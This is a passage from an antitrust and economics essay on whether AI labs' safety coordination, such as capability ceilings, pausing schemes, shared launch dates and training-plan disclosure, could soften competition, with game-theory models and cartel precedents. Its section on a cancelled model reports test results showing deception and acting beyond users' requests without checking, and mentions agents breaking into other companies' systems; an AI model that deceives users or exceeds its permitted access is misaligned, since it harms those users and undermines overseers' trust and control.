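These flaws help preserve competition. A lab that has reached the loss limit can still try to beat its rivals at reinforcement learning, so the same gap that weakens the public's protection from dangerous models also protects customers from collusion.

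A second kind of ceiling limits the computing power used in training. Engineers estimate this in advance by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. A trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens come to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. California's frontier AI law applies above 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, but these thresholds trigger duties and don't cap training. A cap on computing power is easier to apply than a cap on capability because a lab knows before it starts whether a run will exceed it. But labs keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight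 months. At that rate, a lab under a fixed cap would still improve each year as if it had nearly tripled its computing power. The rate has probably risen since AI began to do more of the research.

The third kind limits the rate of progress. The "speed limit" in Amodei's November essay is a waiting period during which a lab may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days and wanted a qualified government agency to be able to increase it substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own, as an experiment. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), safety and security staff can use the new model during those two weeks.

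Amodei argued that even a short wait stops a lab from immediately using a new model to develop its successor. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants the labs to stop altogether, was scathing. He calculated that if AI needs six more generations to escape human control, six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days.

Another way to judge the speed limit is by how much it would slow a lab down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose that a lab takes 120 days to produce a new generation with AI help, and works at half that speed without it. If the lab had no AI help during the wait, a 14-day wait would add seven days and a 90-day wait would add 45. These are upper limits, because the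 lab can keep using its older models while it waits. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would therefore slow it by a few per cent at most, whereas the 90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law could slow it substantially.

A speed limit of this kind restricts how a lab uses its model internally. The lab could still sell the model from the first day, so customers would lose nothing at first, but they would wait longer for the next model.

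The last kind of ceiling, which Amodei's proposed law also includes, applies only after a model fails a test. Parekh describes capability thresholds beyond which a lab could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

### Coordinated pausing, step by step

The most detailed scheme of this last kind is Alaga and Schuett's, from *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead sets out its five steps:

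1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice to build a biological weapon.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure, and they too stop developing and deploying similar models and publish no related research.
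4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put adequate safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The third step does the most to improve safety and also the most to weaken competition. If a failed test stopped only the lab that failed, that lab would fall behind its rivals, which would give it a reason to test late or choose easy tests. When everyone stops, a lab that tests honestly loses less to its rivals. But a lab also has less to gain from getting ahead if another lab's failed test can hold it back. Both effects depend heavily on which models count as "similar". If one lab fails a biology test and the others have to stop only the models trained on the same kind of data, most competition continues. If every general-purpose model counts as similar, all frontier development stops.

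Alaga and Schuett described four ways to put the scheme into practice, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each. From the safest to the most dangerous, they are:

| Version | What commits a lab to pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None, since the lab is obeying the law |
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing except public pressure | Little, if each lab really decides alone |
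| Mutual auditor | Its own contract with an auditor that all the labs use | Significant, but the labs would have an arguable defence |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other labs | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |

The auditor version is the hardest to classify, because each lab agrees to stop if another lab fails a test but makes that promise only to the auditor. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests, which leave the auditor no discretion, would help the labs argue for the rule of reason. He also suggests that the auditor might be treated as a standard-setting body, since a federal statute guarantees such bodies the rule of reason for their standards work. That might not help the labs much, because the statute protects the standards organisation itself and excludes the companies that take part in it.

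Pachocki's limits are hard to place in this ranking. Stanciuc reported that Pachocki had asked rival labs to agree on limits, which would make the plan a pausing agreement. Kaplan understood Pachocki to mean that each lab could adopt the "common limits" individually, which sounds like voluntary pausing. However, several labs acting individually would be unlikely to arrive at the same number on the same scale.

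A ceiling's place in the ranking doesn't predict its economic effect. A ceiling required by law carries the least risk for the labs, but it is also the most likely to stop everyone from exceeding it.

### How a ceiling can raise profit while prices stand still

A simple model, based on one that the economist Harold Hotelling introduced in 1929, shows why labs might profit from a ceiling even if they kept competing on price. Two labs, A and B, stand at opposite ends of a line of length 1, with customers spread evenly between them. A customer's position represents taste, so someone near A's end finds A's models better suited to their work. Each unit of distance from a lab reduces the value of its subscription to the customer by 1. Every customer buys one subscription from one of the labs.

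Both labs start with equally good models. Each can then add a capability gain q, which is worth q to every customer and costs the lab q²/6, so doubling the gain quadruples the cost. Serving customers costs nothing. The labs choose their capability gains first, then their prices.

It is easiest to work backwards from the prices. The customer who is indifferent between the two labs stands at this distance from A:

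x = 1/2 + (qA − qB − pA + pB)/2

Everyone closer buys from A, so x is also A's share of the market, and A's revenue is pA times x. For any given price at B, this revenue is highest when

pA = (1 + qA − qB + pB)/2

The rule for B is the same with the letters swapped. Solving the two equations together gives

pA = 1 + (qA − qB)/3

and A's market share comes to exactly half that number. Multiplying price by share and subtracting the cost of the capability gain gives A's profit:

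(1 + (qA − qB)/3)²/2 − qA²/6

The price depends only on the difference in capability between the labs. When both improve by the same amount, neither can charge more, so customers get the whole improvement at no extra cost.

Each lab has a reason to improve all the same, because it wants to be better than the other. A small increase in qA raises A's revenue at the rate (1 + (qA − qB)/3)/3 and its costs at the rate qA/3. A therefore stops where

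qA = 1 + (qA − qB)/3

B faces the same calculation, and the only equilibrium is for both labs to choose q = 1. Their gains cancel out, so each lab charges 1, serves half the market and earns 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3.

Now suppose the labs accept a ceiling of q = 0. Their models are still equally good, so each lab still charges 1 and serves half the market. But neither spends anything on improvement, so each lab's profit rises by half, to 1/2. Customers pay the same price as before for a model that is worth 1 less to each of them, and since the customers add up to 1, they lose 1 in total.

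A lab that cheated while its rival kept to the ceiling would earn even more. With qB at 0, its stopping rule becomes q = 1 + q/3, which gives q = 1.5. It would charge 1.5, serve three quarters of the market and earn 1.5²/2 − 1.5²/6 = 0.75.

| | Capability gain | Price | Market share | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs compete | 1 each | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| Both keep to the ceiling | 0 each | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
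| One lab cheats | 1.5 and 0 | 1.50 and 0.50 | 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.75 and 0.125 |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma, with capability in place of price. Whether the labs could resist the 0.75 from cheating depends on how quickly they would catch and punish a cheater. An antitrust authority that watched only subscription prices would see no difference between the first two rows of the table.

### What the ceiling has to prevent

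The two labs together gain 1/3 from the ceiling and their customers lose 1, a net loss of 2/3 before counting any effect on outsiders. The ceiling raises total welfare only if it prevents harm to outsiders worth more than 2/3. Customers in the model spend 1 altogether, so the harm prevented must exceed two thirds of the industry's revenue for as long as the ceiling lasts.

In his September essay, Amodei warned of a botnet that might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose the industry took in $150 billion while a ceiling was in force. The ceiling would then have to prevent at least $100 billion in expected damage, which means making a $500 billion disaster at least 20 percentage points less likely. That is a large reduction for a temporary restraint to achieve. If the disaster were human extinction, a tiny reduction in the risk would be enough. People who disagree about a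 ceiling are therefore often disagreeing about the danger, which competition economists can't settle.

A milder ceiling has a lower hurdle. At q = 1/2, each lab earns 1/2 − 1/24, or about 0.46, while customers lose 1/2, so the net loss is only 1/4. But the labs still get three quarters of the extra profit they would get from a complete freeze, because the last part of the race is the most expensive. A modest limit can therefore be very attractive to the labs, and its modesty is weak evidence that they have nothing to gain from it.

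Leaving outside harm aside, the labs improve too little even without a ceiling, because customers keep the benefit of any improvement that both labs make. A gain of q at both labs is worth q to customers and costs the labs q²/3 between them, so the best outcome is q = 1.5 each, but competition produces only 1. A ceiling therefore can't be defended here on the ground that the labs waste money by duplicating each other's work.

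The exact numbers follow from the assumed cost of q²/6 and should not be read as estimates for AI. Some of the omissions matter more than the numbers:

- Every customer buys whatever the quality, so better models never enlarge the market. In reality they do. If raising capability from 0 to 1 brought in a third more customers at the same price, each lab would earn 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2 by competing, exactly what it earns under the ceiling, and the extra profit would disappear.
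- Tastes stay the same. A ceiling might make the labs' models more alike and easier to swap. If the cost of distance fell from 1 to 2/3, the price would fall to 2/3 as well, and each lab would again earn only 1/3.
- The labs choose once. Real models help to build their successors, so a small lead can grow, which makes both the race and the temptation to cheat stronger.
- There are two identical labs and no outsiders. A real ceiling would have to survive developers that never accepted it.

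The first omission is probably the most serious. Unlike the demand for antiknocks, the demand for AI is growing quickly, and much of that growth comes from models that can do things earlier models could not. A long freeze might well cost the labs more in lost customers than it saved them in research. A short or partial ceiling is more likely to raise profit, since it would cut spending on the most expensive part of the race and lose fewer sales.

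Evidence from the labs is thin. Besides the 14-day wait, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh notes Amodei's observation that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the economic model, a lab that holds back alone loses money. Yet Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times. Investors may have hoped that a law would soon hold back Anthropic's rivals too, or thought that six weeks hardly mattered. The shares had also fallen below their offer price the week before, so the rise may have had nothing to do with pacing.

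### A number to stop at

The model assumes that the labs know where the ceiling is. Firms that collude tacitly usually have to find such a limit by trial and error, but a public number can make that unnecessary, even if it isn't binding.

Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango found an example in American states that capped credit card interest rates during the 1980s. *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (2003) reports that many banks charged the maximum early in the decade, even where the cap was so high that competing banks should have charged less. This pattern suggested tacit collusion at the cap. The apparent collusion weakened as the market became national and banks faced more rivals.

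The parallel with AI is loose, because the banks wanted high rates and raised theirs to a legal maximum, whereas labs that wanted less competition would stop early. But labs also have to choose a common point, and a loss score or a 60-day wait is far clearer than a general wish to be careful. A lab could announce that it had reached the limit and was stopping there, and its rivals would know exactly how to follow.

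### The smog case

Car makers have twice faced competition cases over limits on product quality rather than on prices, both concerning pollution. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. It alleged that they had conspired since at least 1953 to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing equipment to control vehicle air pollution.

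In the Department's account, the companies had agreed to treat smog control as a joint effort in which nobody would seek a competitive advantage. A 1955 agreement let each of them use the others' patents on such equipment free of charge. They also agreed to judge outside inventors' patents jointly and to install new devices only on a common date. The Department listed three occasions on which they had agreed to delay:

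- In 1961 they put off fitting a device that captures fumes from the crankcase to cars outside California until the 1963 models, though they could have fitted it to the 1962 models.
- In 1962 and 1963 they delayed an improved version of the same device.
- In 1964 they agreed to tell California's regulators that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices from independent suppliers, which made such controls compulsory for the 1966 models, and the car makers managed to meet the earlier date with systems of their own.

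Sharing patents free of charge can spread an invention quickly, but a company that must share every invention with its rivals gets no lead from inventing. In the two-lab model, qA and qB are always equal, so neither firm can earn back what it spends on q.

The companies settled without a trial, admitting nothing and paying no fine, and the court entered a consent decree in October 1969. The decree barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about applied research on them, but did not restrict basic research. It also ended the 1955 agreement, required the companies to license the patents free to anyone who asked, and restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards.

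The case settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true or whether the per se rule applied. It is therefore a weak precedent, but it does show that the Justice Department was prepared to treat an agreement to innovate slowly as a violation of Section 1, even without alleging price fixing.

### The AdBlue decision

The European Commission went further in its *Car Emissions* decision of 8 July 2021. Diesel engines produce harmful nitrogen oxides, and car makers can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank, which takes up space, or more frequent refills, which annoy drivers.

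Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche) held regular technical meetings about this technology. The Commission found that between June 2009 and October 2014 they agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and the distance a car should cover between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue a car would use on average. They also exchanged commercially sensitive information on these points. Each company could then be confident that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, even though the technology made this possible. The Commission found no sign that the companies coordinated on the illegal software behind Volkswagen's separate emissions scandal.

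Article 101 expressly covers agreements that "limit or control" technical development, but the Commission had never before condemned a cartel on that ground alone, without price fixing or division of markets. It classed the conduct as a restriction "by object", meaning one so likely to harm competition that the Commission need not prove its actual effects. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, a total of €875 million, after taking the novelty of the case into account. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All the companies admitted their part and settled.

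The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable. They could standardise the filler neck through which a driver adds AdBlue, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. These helped the technology work without limiting how well any company's cars cleaned their exhaust. For AI labs, the closest equivalents would be a common format for safety tests or shared software for monitoring models, as long as each lab remained free to do better than the others.

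### Holding back the cure or the hazard

Both cases support the main point of the two-lab model, that rivals can have a motive to agree on quality while they compete on price. Authorities on both sides of the Atlantic have treated such agreements as serious. A capability ceiling resembles them in form, since labs that accept one give up the chance to build something better than their rivals'.

A capability ceiling differs from the car makers' agreements in what the members hold back. The car makers held back a safety technology, which left their customers with worse cars and everyone else with dirtier air. A capability ceiling would hold back the hazard itself, so customers would still get worse models, but outsiders would be safer if the danger is real. In the model's terms, the smog agreement adds outside harm to the loss of 2/3, whereas the AI agreement subtracts it. The AdBlue agreement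 protected nobody, so nobody could have defended it on that ground. How far competition law would let a court weigh this difference is a separate question.

The difference is smaller for some parts of the labs' proposals. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, labs would stop publishing research related to a dangerous capability. This makes sense if the research explains how to make a weapon, but it could also keep other labs from learning how to defend against one. Common safety standards carry a similar risk. An agreed minimum is consistent with the AdBlue decision if each lab remains free to exceed it. But if labs come to understand that nobody will spend more on safeguards than the standard requires, they are limiting protection against the hazard rather than the hazard itself, as the car makers did. A lab has a commercial reason to prefer this second arrangement, because safeguards cost money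 and customers may not pay extra for them.

A ceiling can also slow safety work by accident, because capable models are useful for that work. During its delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, and its models found many of them. Anthropic's waiting period avoids part of the problem by exempting safety and security work. But the exemption is hard to define, because a model that can find flaws in its developer's systems can also find them in other people's.

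## Shared timing of model releases

Instead of accepting a ceiling on model capabilities, labs could build whatever they liked and coordinate only on when to release their models. Labs also compete on launch dates, so this could still soften competition, even though it sounds milder than a ceiling because every model is eventually released.

A lab that launches first can sign up customers before its rivals have anything as good. Some of those customers will stay, because a business that has built its software around one model has to test and rewrite that software before switching. Labs launch sooner because they fear losing customers to rivals. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman reportedly declared a "code red" inside OpenAI, and GPT-5.2 came out within two weeks. Competition law generally treats earlier launches as a benefit. Felstead quotes an EU regulation on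 joint research that lists "a quicker launch" of products among the reasons to let rivals cooperate.

Hurrying reduces safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can each move faster by taking fewer precautions, where the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. In the model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners than one that has to guess. A shared timetable's effect on safety, as well as on competition, therefore depends partly on how much the labs learn about each other from it.

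### Launch now or wait a quarter

Suppose that labs A and B each have a new model and can launch it now or next quarter. Waiting saves a lab $20 million, because it can finish its work at a normal pace and doesn't have to rent computing power at short notice. Launching now earns it $5 million from people who would not have bought the old model. If only one lab launches now, it also takes $30 million of profit from the other. Measured against what they earn if both wait, the results in millions of dollars are:

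| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| Only A launches now | +15 | −30 |
| Both launch now | −15 | −15 |

A is 15 better off if it launches now, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both launch now, and both end up worse off than if both had waited. A shared date next quarter would be worth 15 to each.

More generally, let c be what a lab saves by waiting, g what it earns from new customers by launching now, and s what it can take from its rival. A shared delay pays both labs, and neither would wait without one, when

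g < c < g + s

If c is below g, both labs would rather launch now even if they could agree to wait, so they have no commercial reason to set a shared date. This is likely when demand is growing fast. If c is above g + s, each lab waits even without an agreement. The problem arises when c is between g and g + s, because a lab then hurries only to take customers from its rival or to keep its own.

The delay hurts customers. Suppose having both new models this quarter would be worth $60 million to them beyond what they pay. The shared date then saves the labs $30 million but loses customers $60 million, a net loss of $30 million unless the delay prevents harm to others. Customers may recover part of their loss if the extra quarter makes the models better. But if every later generation also slips by a quarter, they lose a similar amount each time.

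The labs may not need an agreement to delay their releases. If B has a finished model ready, it can respond quickly when A launches. If B responded halfway through the quarter, A would keep the customers it took for only half the time, and going first would earn it 5 + 15 − 20 = 0. If B responded faster, A would lose money by going first, so both can wait. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole proved a similar result in 1985 for firms adopting a new technology. They showed that late adoption by both firms can be an equilibrium when going first gains a firm little, but that each firm tries to adopt just before the other when it gains a lot. Which case applies to AI depends on how easily customers switch back. If they stay with the lab they switched to, a lead of one week is worth nearly the whole 30.

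### Four kinds of timetable

A common launch date softens competition most. Each lab learns exactly when the others will launch, and none can gain by being early or lose by being late, so s no longer affects the calculation. The slowest lab benefits most because it has time to catch up while the others hold back their finished models.

Under a minimum testing period, a lab must wait at least, say, 30 days between finishing a model and releasing it. If lab A finishes two weeks before lab B, it can still launch two weeks earlier, so both still have reason to train quickly. The rule removes only the incentive to gain days by skimping on tests. If a lab announces that testing has started, its rivals know the earliest possible launch date a month ahead. Otherwise, they learn only after the launch that the model had been ready for at least 30 days, which is of little use to them.

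Publicly announcing a release date in advance gives rivals time to react. A lab then has less reason to rush out a half-finished model for fear of a surprise launch, because it can wait for a competitor's notice before speeding up. It also has less reason to go first, since a rival with a model ready can launch on the same day. But notice also helps customers, because a business can put off signing a long contract if it knows a better model is due next month.

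Once a lab has joined the queue at a shared government or independent tester, it has no reason to hurry, because nothing it does will move it up. But labs might then race to join, and submit models before they are ready. If the queue is visible, each lab can also see which rivals have a model nearly finished and roughly when each will launch. Launch dates also depend on when the tester announces its results. Suppose four labs submit on the same day and the tester needs three weeks for each model. If it announces each result when ready, the labs can launch after 3, 6, 9 and 12 weeks, or 7.5 weeks on average. If it announces all the results together, all four labs must wait 12 weeks and can then launch on the same date.

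### The truck makers' calendar

From 1997 to 2011, the European truck makers MAN, Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF coordinated when to introduce the technology needed to meet new EU emission standards, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines truck producers € 2.93 billion for participating in a cartel* (2016). The standards, Euro 3 to Euro 6, required new trucks to run cleaner from certain dates, but a maker could sell compliant trucks earlier. The companies also coordinated their list prices and how to pass the cost of the technology on to customers.

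The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2022) recounts that senior managers at truck makers sometimes agreed not to introduce a technology before a certain date. The trade document *Summary of European Commission settlement decision in truck cartel case* gives the example of the Euro 3 emission standard. The makers agreed to hold compliant trucks back until the law required them to sell them, and also agreed on a range for the surcharge. They didn't have to negotiate a date because legislators had already published one. According to the Commission, they were not trying to evade the standards. They could meet the standards in full and still break competition law by agreeing that nobody would meet them early. A legal minimum of 30 days' testing could serve AI labs in the same way, if they came to understand that nobody would test for longer.

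The truck market was already transparent, with a good deal of lawful information about orders, delivery periods and prices. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Royal Mail Group Limited v DAF Trucks Limited & Others* (2020), a British ruling in a damages case, quotes the Commission's finding that one of the remaining uncertainties was the "future market behaviour of competing truck producers". The truck makers held meetings to reduce that uncertainty. Vestager (2017), in *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on fining Scania for participating in trucks cartel*, quoted an invitation from Scania, the sixth member: "An exchange of information should always be the basis of our meeting". AI labs are in a similar position. Their prices and benchmark scores are public, so the date of the next launch is among the more valuable pieces of information they still keep from each other.

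The Commission fined the five companies €2.93 billion in July 2016, though MAN paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Scania refused to settle and was fined €880.5 million in September 2017. It lost in the General Court in 2022, and the Court of Justice of the European Union later dismissed its appeal. Scania had argued that its employees in Germany did not know they were continuing what top managers had begun. The General Court replied that the company's awareness matters, not that of individual employees, according to its press release *The General Court dismisses Scania's action and maintains the fine* (2022). A lab's safety engineers could likewise make their employer liable by agreeing on a release schedule with their counterparts at other labs, even if they considered it purely technical.

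The Commission treated prices and timing as parts of a single infringement, so the trucks decisions don't settle how it would judge an agreement on timing alone. Its later AdBlue decision, which involved no price fixing, suggests it would not be lenient. Vestager said it was important for truck makers to bring cleaner technology to market "as early as possible", and that this benefited the environment as well as customers. If releasing an AI model early is itself dangerous, her environmental argument would instead support delay.

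### Fare notices as proposals and threats

American airlines showed what rivals can do with advance notice alone. In December 1992 the US government sued eight of them and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), the airline-owned company that distributed their fares. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994) sets out the government's account and the settlement. The airlines settled without a trial and admitted nothing.

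At least once every workday, each airline sent ATP its fare changes, and ATP passed them to the other airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. A fare could carry a first ticket date, when it was supposed to go on sale, and a last ticket date, when it was supposed to end. It could also carry footnote codes that travel agents could not see. The airlines ran programs that sorted all the fares by code and date and revealed which changes belonged together.

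An airline proposed an increase by filing a higher fare with a first ticket date a few weeks away. Nobody could buy a ticket at that fare yet, so filing it lost the airline no passengers. Rivals that agreed filed the same fare and date, and those that wanted something else filed a different fare or different routes as a counterproposal. If the date approached without a consensus, the airlines postponed it. A Continental employee said they could delay an increase "again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers. When every significant airline had filed the same fares and date, they raised prices together.

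Threats needed a second market. The government described an exchange between American and Delta in April 1989:

1. American offered a discount on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, its own hubs. Delta offered the discount on all of its flights on the route.
2. American matched Delta on all its flights, but added a last ticket date only a few days away, a sign that it did not want the wider discount to continue.
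3. American also filed the discount for just two flights, with a first ticket date in the future. This was its proposal.
4. American filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, which were Delta's hubs, with the same code and the same last ticket date. This was its threat.
5. Delta withdrew its discounts and refiled them for two specific flights. American then dropped the Dallas–Atlanta fares, before their last ticket date had arrived.

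A Delta employee had recognised the Atlanta fares as "obvious retaliation". The outcome raised the price of a Dallas–Chicago round trip by up to $138 for many travellers. The government counted more than fifty such agreements. Its expert estimated that one of them had cost passengers at least $11 million in 29 of the 400 markets it affected.

The airlines' end dates for sales were too unreliable to help passengers plan much, which weakens any defence of them as a service to customers. The dates were wrong 54% of the time. In 28% of cases the fare was still on sale fifteen or more days after its supposed end, and in 13% the airline withdrew it early.

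The settlement banned first ticket dates for ten years, so any fare an airline published had to be on sale already. It allowed last ticket dates only in narrow cases, chiefly when the airline advertised the end of a sale to the public or matched a rival's sale. Airlines could no longer use codes to link fares, or publish fares that no sensible customer would buy and that served only as messages. ATP could not show fare changes to airlines before it sent them to the reservation systems. Airlines could still say publicly that they expected fares to rise, as long as they gave no dates or amounts for particular routes, and set their own fares in light of everything their rivals had published.

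A launch notice could be used in the same way if a lab can withdraw it without penalty. For example, one lab announces a model for 1 March, a second announces its own for 1 April, and the first then moves to 1 April, all before either has lost a customer. The first lab could also threaten to halve its price for coding customers on the day the second launches. Labs have far fewer products than airlines have routes, so they have less to trade, but they also have less need for coded messages.

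The settlement also suggests that some notices need no restriction. Labs already publish the dates on which they will retire old models, and customers rely on those dates to move their software in time. A notice to customers that a lab regularly honours is poorly suited to bargaining with rivals, because each change would hurt the lab's standing with customers. Whether a public notice is evidence of an agreement is a separate legal question.

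### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

A lab can hold back a model without agreeing on a release date with other labs, as OpenAI did in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In tests, the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what users asked without checking with them.

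In the example's terms, c was above g + s. A model that deceives its users can bring lawsuits and drive away business customers, and OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems only two months earlier. The sales at stake were probably also smaller than usual, since GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale that same month. OpenAI still gave something up by cancelling the new model, which would have been a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

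OpenAI would have borne much of the harm itself, as with its two-week pause in training. But a model that made it slightly easier to build a biological weapon might still please every paying customer, in which case c would be far too low to make a lab wait.

Rivals also learned from the announcement that they no longer had to expect a new OpenAI model in October. If one of them competed less hard as a result, that would be intelligent adaptation, which both US and European law permit.

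### Whether launches cluster

If labs coordinated their launches, their release dates might cluster, and some release dates do cluster. In February 2025, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI released Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 within ten days. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came two days apart that August. In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on the 12th, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google released Gemini 3 on the 18th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both appeared on 5 February 2026.

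Chance alone would produce much of this clustering. Suppose four labs each launch five models a year on random days. There are 150 ways to pair launches from different labs, and two random days fall within a week of each other about 4% of the time. About six pairs of launches a year would therefore fall within a week of each other without any coordination or rivalry.

The November 2025 releases are harder to attribute to chance. Under the same assumptions, four labs would all launch within twelve days about once in ten years. Even that overstates the surprise, since anyone who searches two years of dates will find some striking run. Still, something other than luck was probably at work, and several possible explanations don't involve collusion. Labs get new generations of chips at around the same time, and they may all want a model out before the end of the year. Competition also gives a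 lab with a nearly finished model good reason to release it when a rival does, so that the rival doesn't get a month of attention to itself.

The two-lab example shows why release dates alone can't reveal collusion. The labs both launch now if they race and both launch next quarter if they collude, so an outsider sees two launches on the same day either way. The difference is how long the labs held their finished models, which only their internal records would show. Long gaps between model generations would be more suspicious than clustered releases, though a hard technical problem can also cause long gaps. The autumn of 2026 doesn't look much like shared restraint. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month, a pace that Gangwar called "breakneck".

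### A testing period that tells rivals little

Of the four arrangements, a minimum testing period has the strongest safety justification. Testers need time to find problems like the ones OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, and testing time is easy to cut when a rival is about to launch. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving some testers days, when it had once given them months. A minimum protects careful labs from losing customers to labs that skip tests. It does less to address dangers that arise before release, such as the July break-in.

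Even this arrangement favors labs over customers. In the example, if both labs would otherwise launch immediately, a 30-day wait gives each about a third of the gain from the full quarter's delay, or $5 million. Customers lose about $20 million. Their loss would be smaller if labs already spend part of that time testing. But the labs still profit a little from a rule that binds them all, which is a reason to let someone else choose the number of days.

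The version that reveals least to rivals would work roughly as follows. A regulator sets a minimum wait of 30 days before launch. The wait starts when a lab finishes a model and gives an independent tester a digital fingerprint of it, which can later show whether the lab has changed the model. The tester tells nobody. After 30 days, a lab whose model has passed can launch on any date it likes, and the tester confirms only at launch that the lab waited long enough. If the lab makes a substantial change to the model, the wait starts again.

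The tester also needs enough staff to examine several models at once. Otherwise, a lab that has to wait can infer that a rival's model is already being tested. The tester also should not be a competitor. Felstead lists cross-red-teaming, in which labs probe one another's models for weaknesses, as a useful form of safety collaboration. But if a lab had to pass such a test before every launch, its rivals would get to study each model before any customer could buy it.

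If a model fails testing and the result is kept secret, other developers might develop a model with the same hazard. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, they would hear of the failure. Alternatively, the tester could describe the hazard to a government agency, which could tell other labs what behaviour to look for without revealing the lab's name or planned launch date. Rivals might still guess which lab it was, particularly if only one was known to be close to a launch.

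## Telling rivals about training plans

A lab has already trained a model by the time it chooses a launch date. Rivals who hear about a training run before it starts can still change their own plans, and mutual disclosure would give labs this early notice of each other's runs.

Suppose a lab tells its rivals in December that on 1 January it will start a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, mainly to improve coding. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run will take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, and finish in late April. With another two or three months for reinforcement learning and testing, the model should go on sale in July. The size of the run is a rough guide to the model's quality, and the focus on coding shows which customers it is for. The rivals therefore know roughly what product they will be competing with the following summer.

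Information about the past mainly helps firms catch a cheat, as in Salop's example. Information about the future can soften competition even if nobody has promised anything and nobody retaliates. Suppose labs A and B are each choosing between a normal run and a giant one that costs $400 million more. A lab that goes giant alone gains $300 million of business, and the lab it leaves behind loses $600 million, partly because prices for second-best models fall. If both go giant, the gains and losses cancel out. Let p be the probability, in B's eyes, that A goes giant. B should go giant when

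600p + 300(1 − p) > 400, or p > 1/3.

If the labs know nothing about each other's plans, each may well put p above one third. Both then do giant runs in case the other does, and each ends up $400 million worse off than if both had done normal runs. If A can convince B that it plans a normal run, p falls to zero and B saves its money. A has no reason to lie, because a lone giant run would cost it $400 million and bring in only $300 million. If a lone giant run brought in more than it cost, A would be tempted to lie, and B would want proof.

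Customers lose the better models that the two giant training runs would have produced. People who fear those models would be relieved, which is why safety advocates want labs to see each other's plans.

Labs already reveal some of their plans in public, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they announced delays to large training runs. Private exchanges between rivals raise more concern under competition law.

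### From lumber mills to oil company salaries

Section 1 covers agreements between rivals to exchange information, along with other facilitating practices they agree on. Courts usually judge these exchanges under the rule of reason. They may also treat an exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement on prices, which would be illegal per se.

The Supreme Court's first major case on rivals sharing information, *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921), concerned hardwood producers who made about a third of the country's output. They sent their trade association daily sales reports, copies of invoices, stock figures and price lists. They also estimated their production for the next two months, and the association's statistician warned them at regular meetings against overproducing. The Court found the arrangement illegal. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that the Sherman Act did not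 require rivals to compete blindly.

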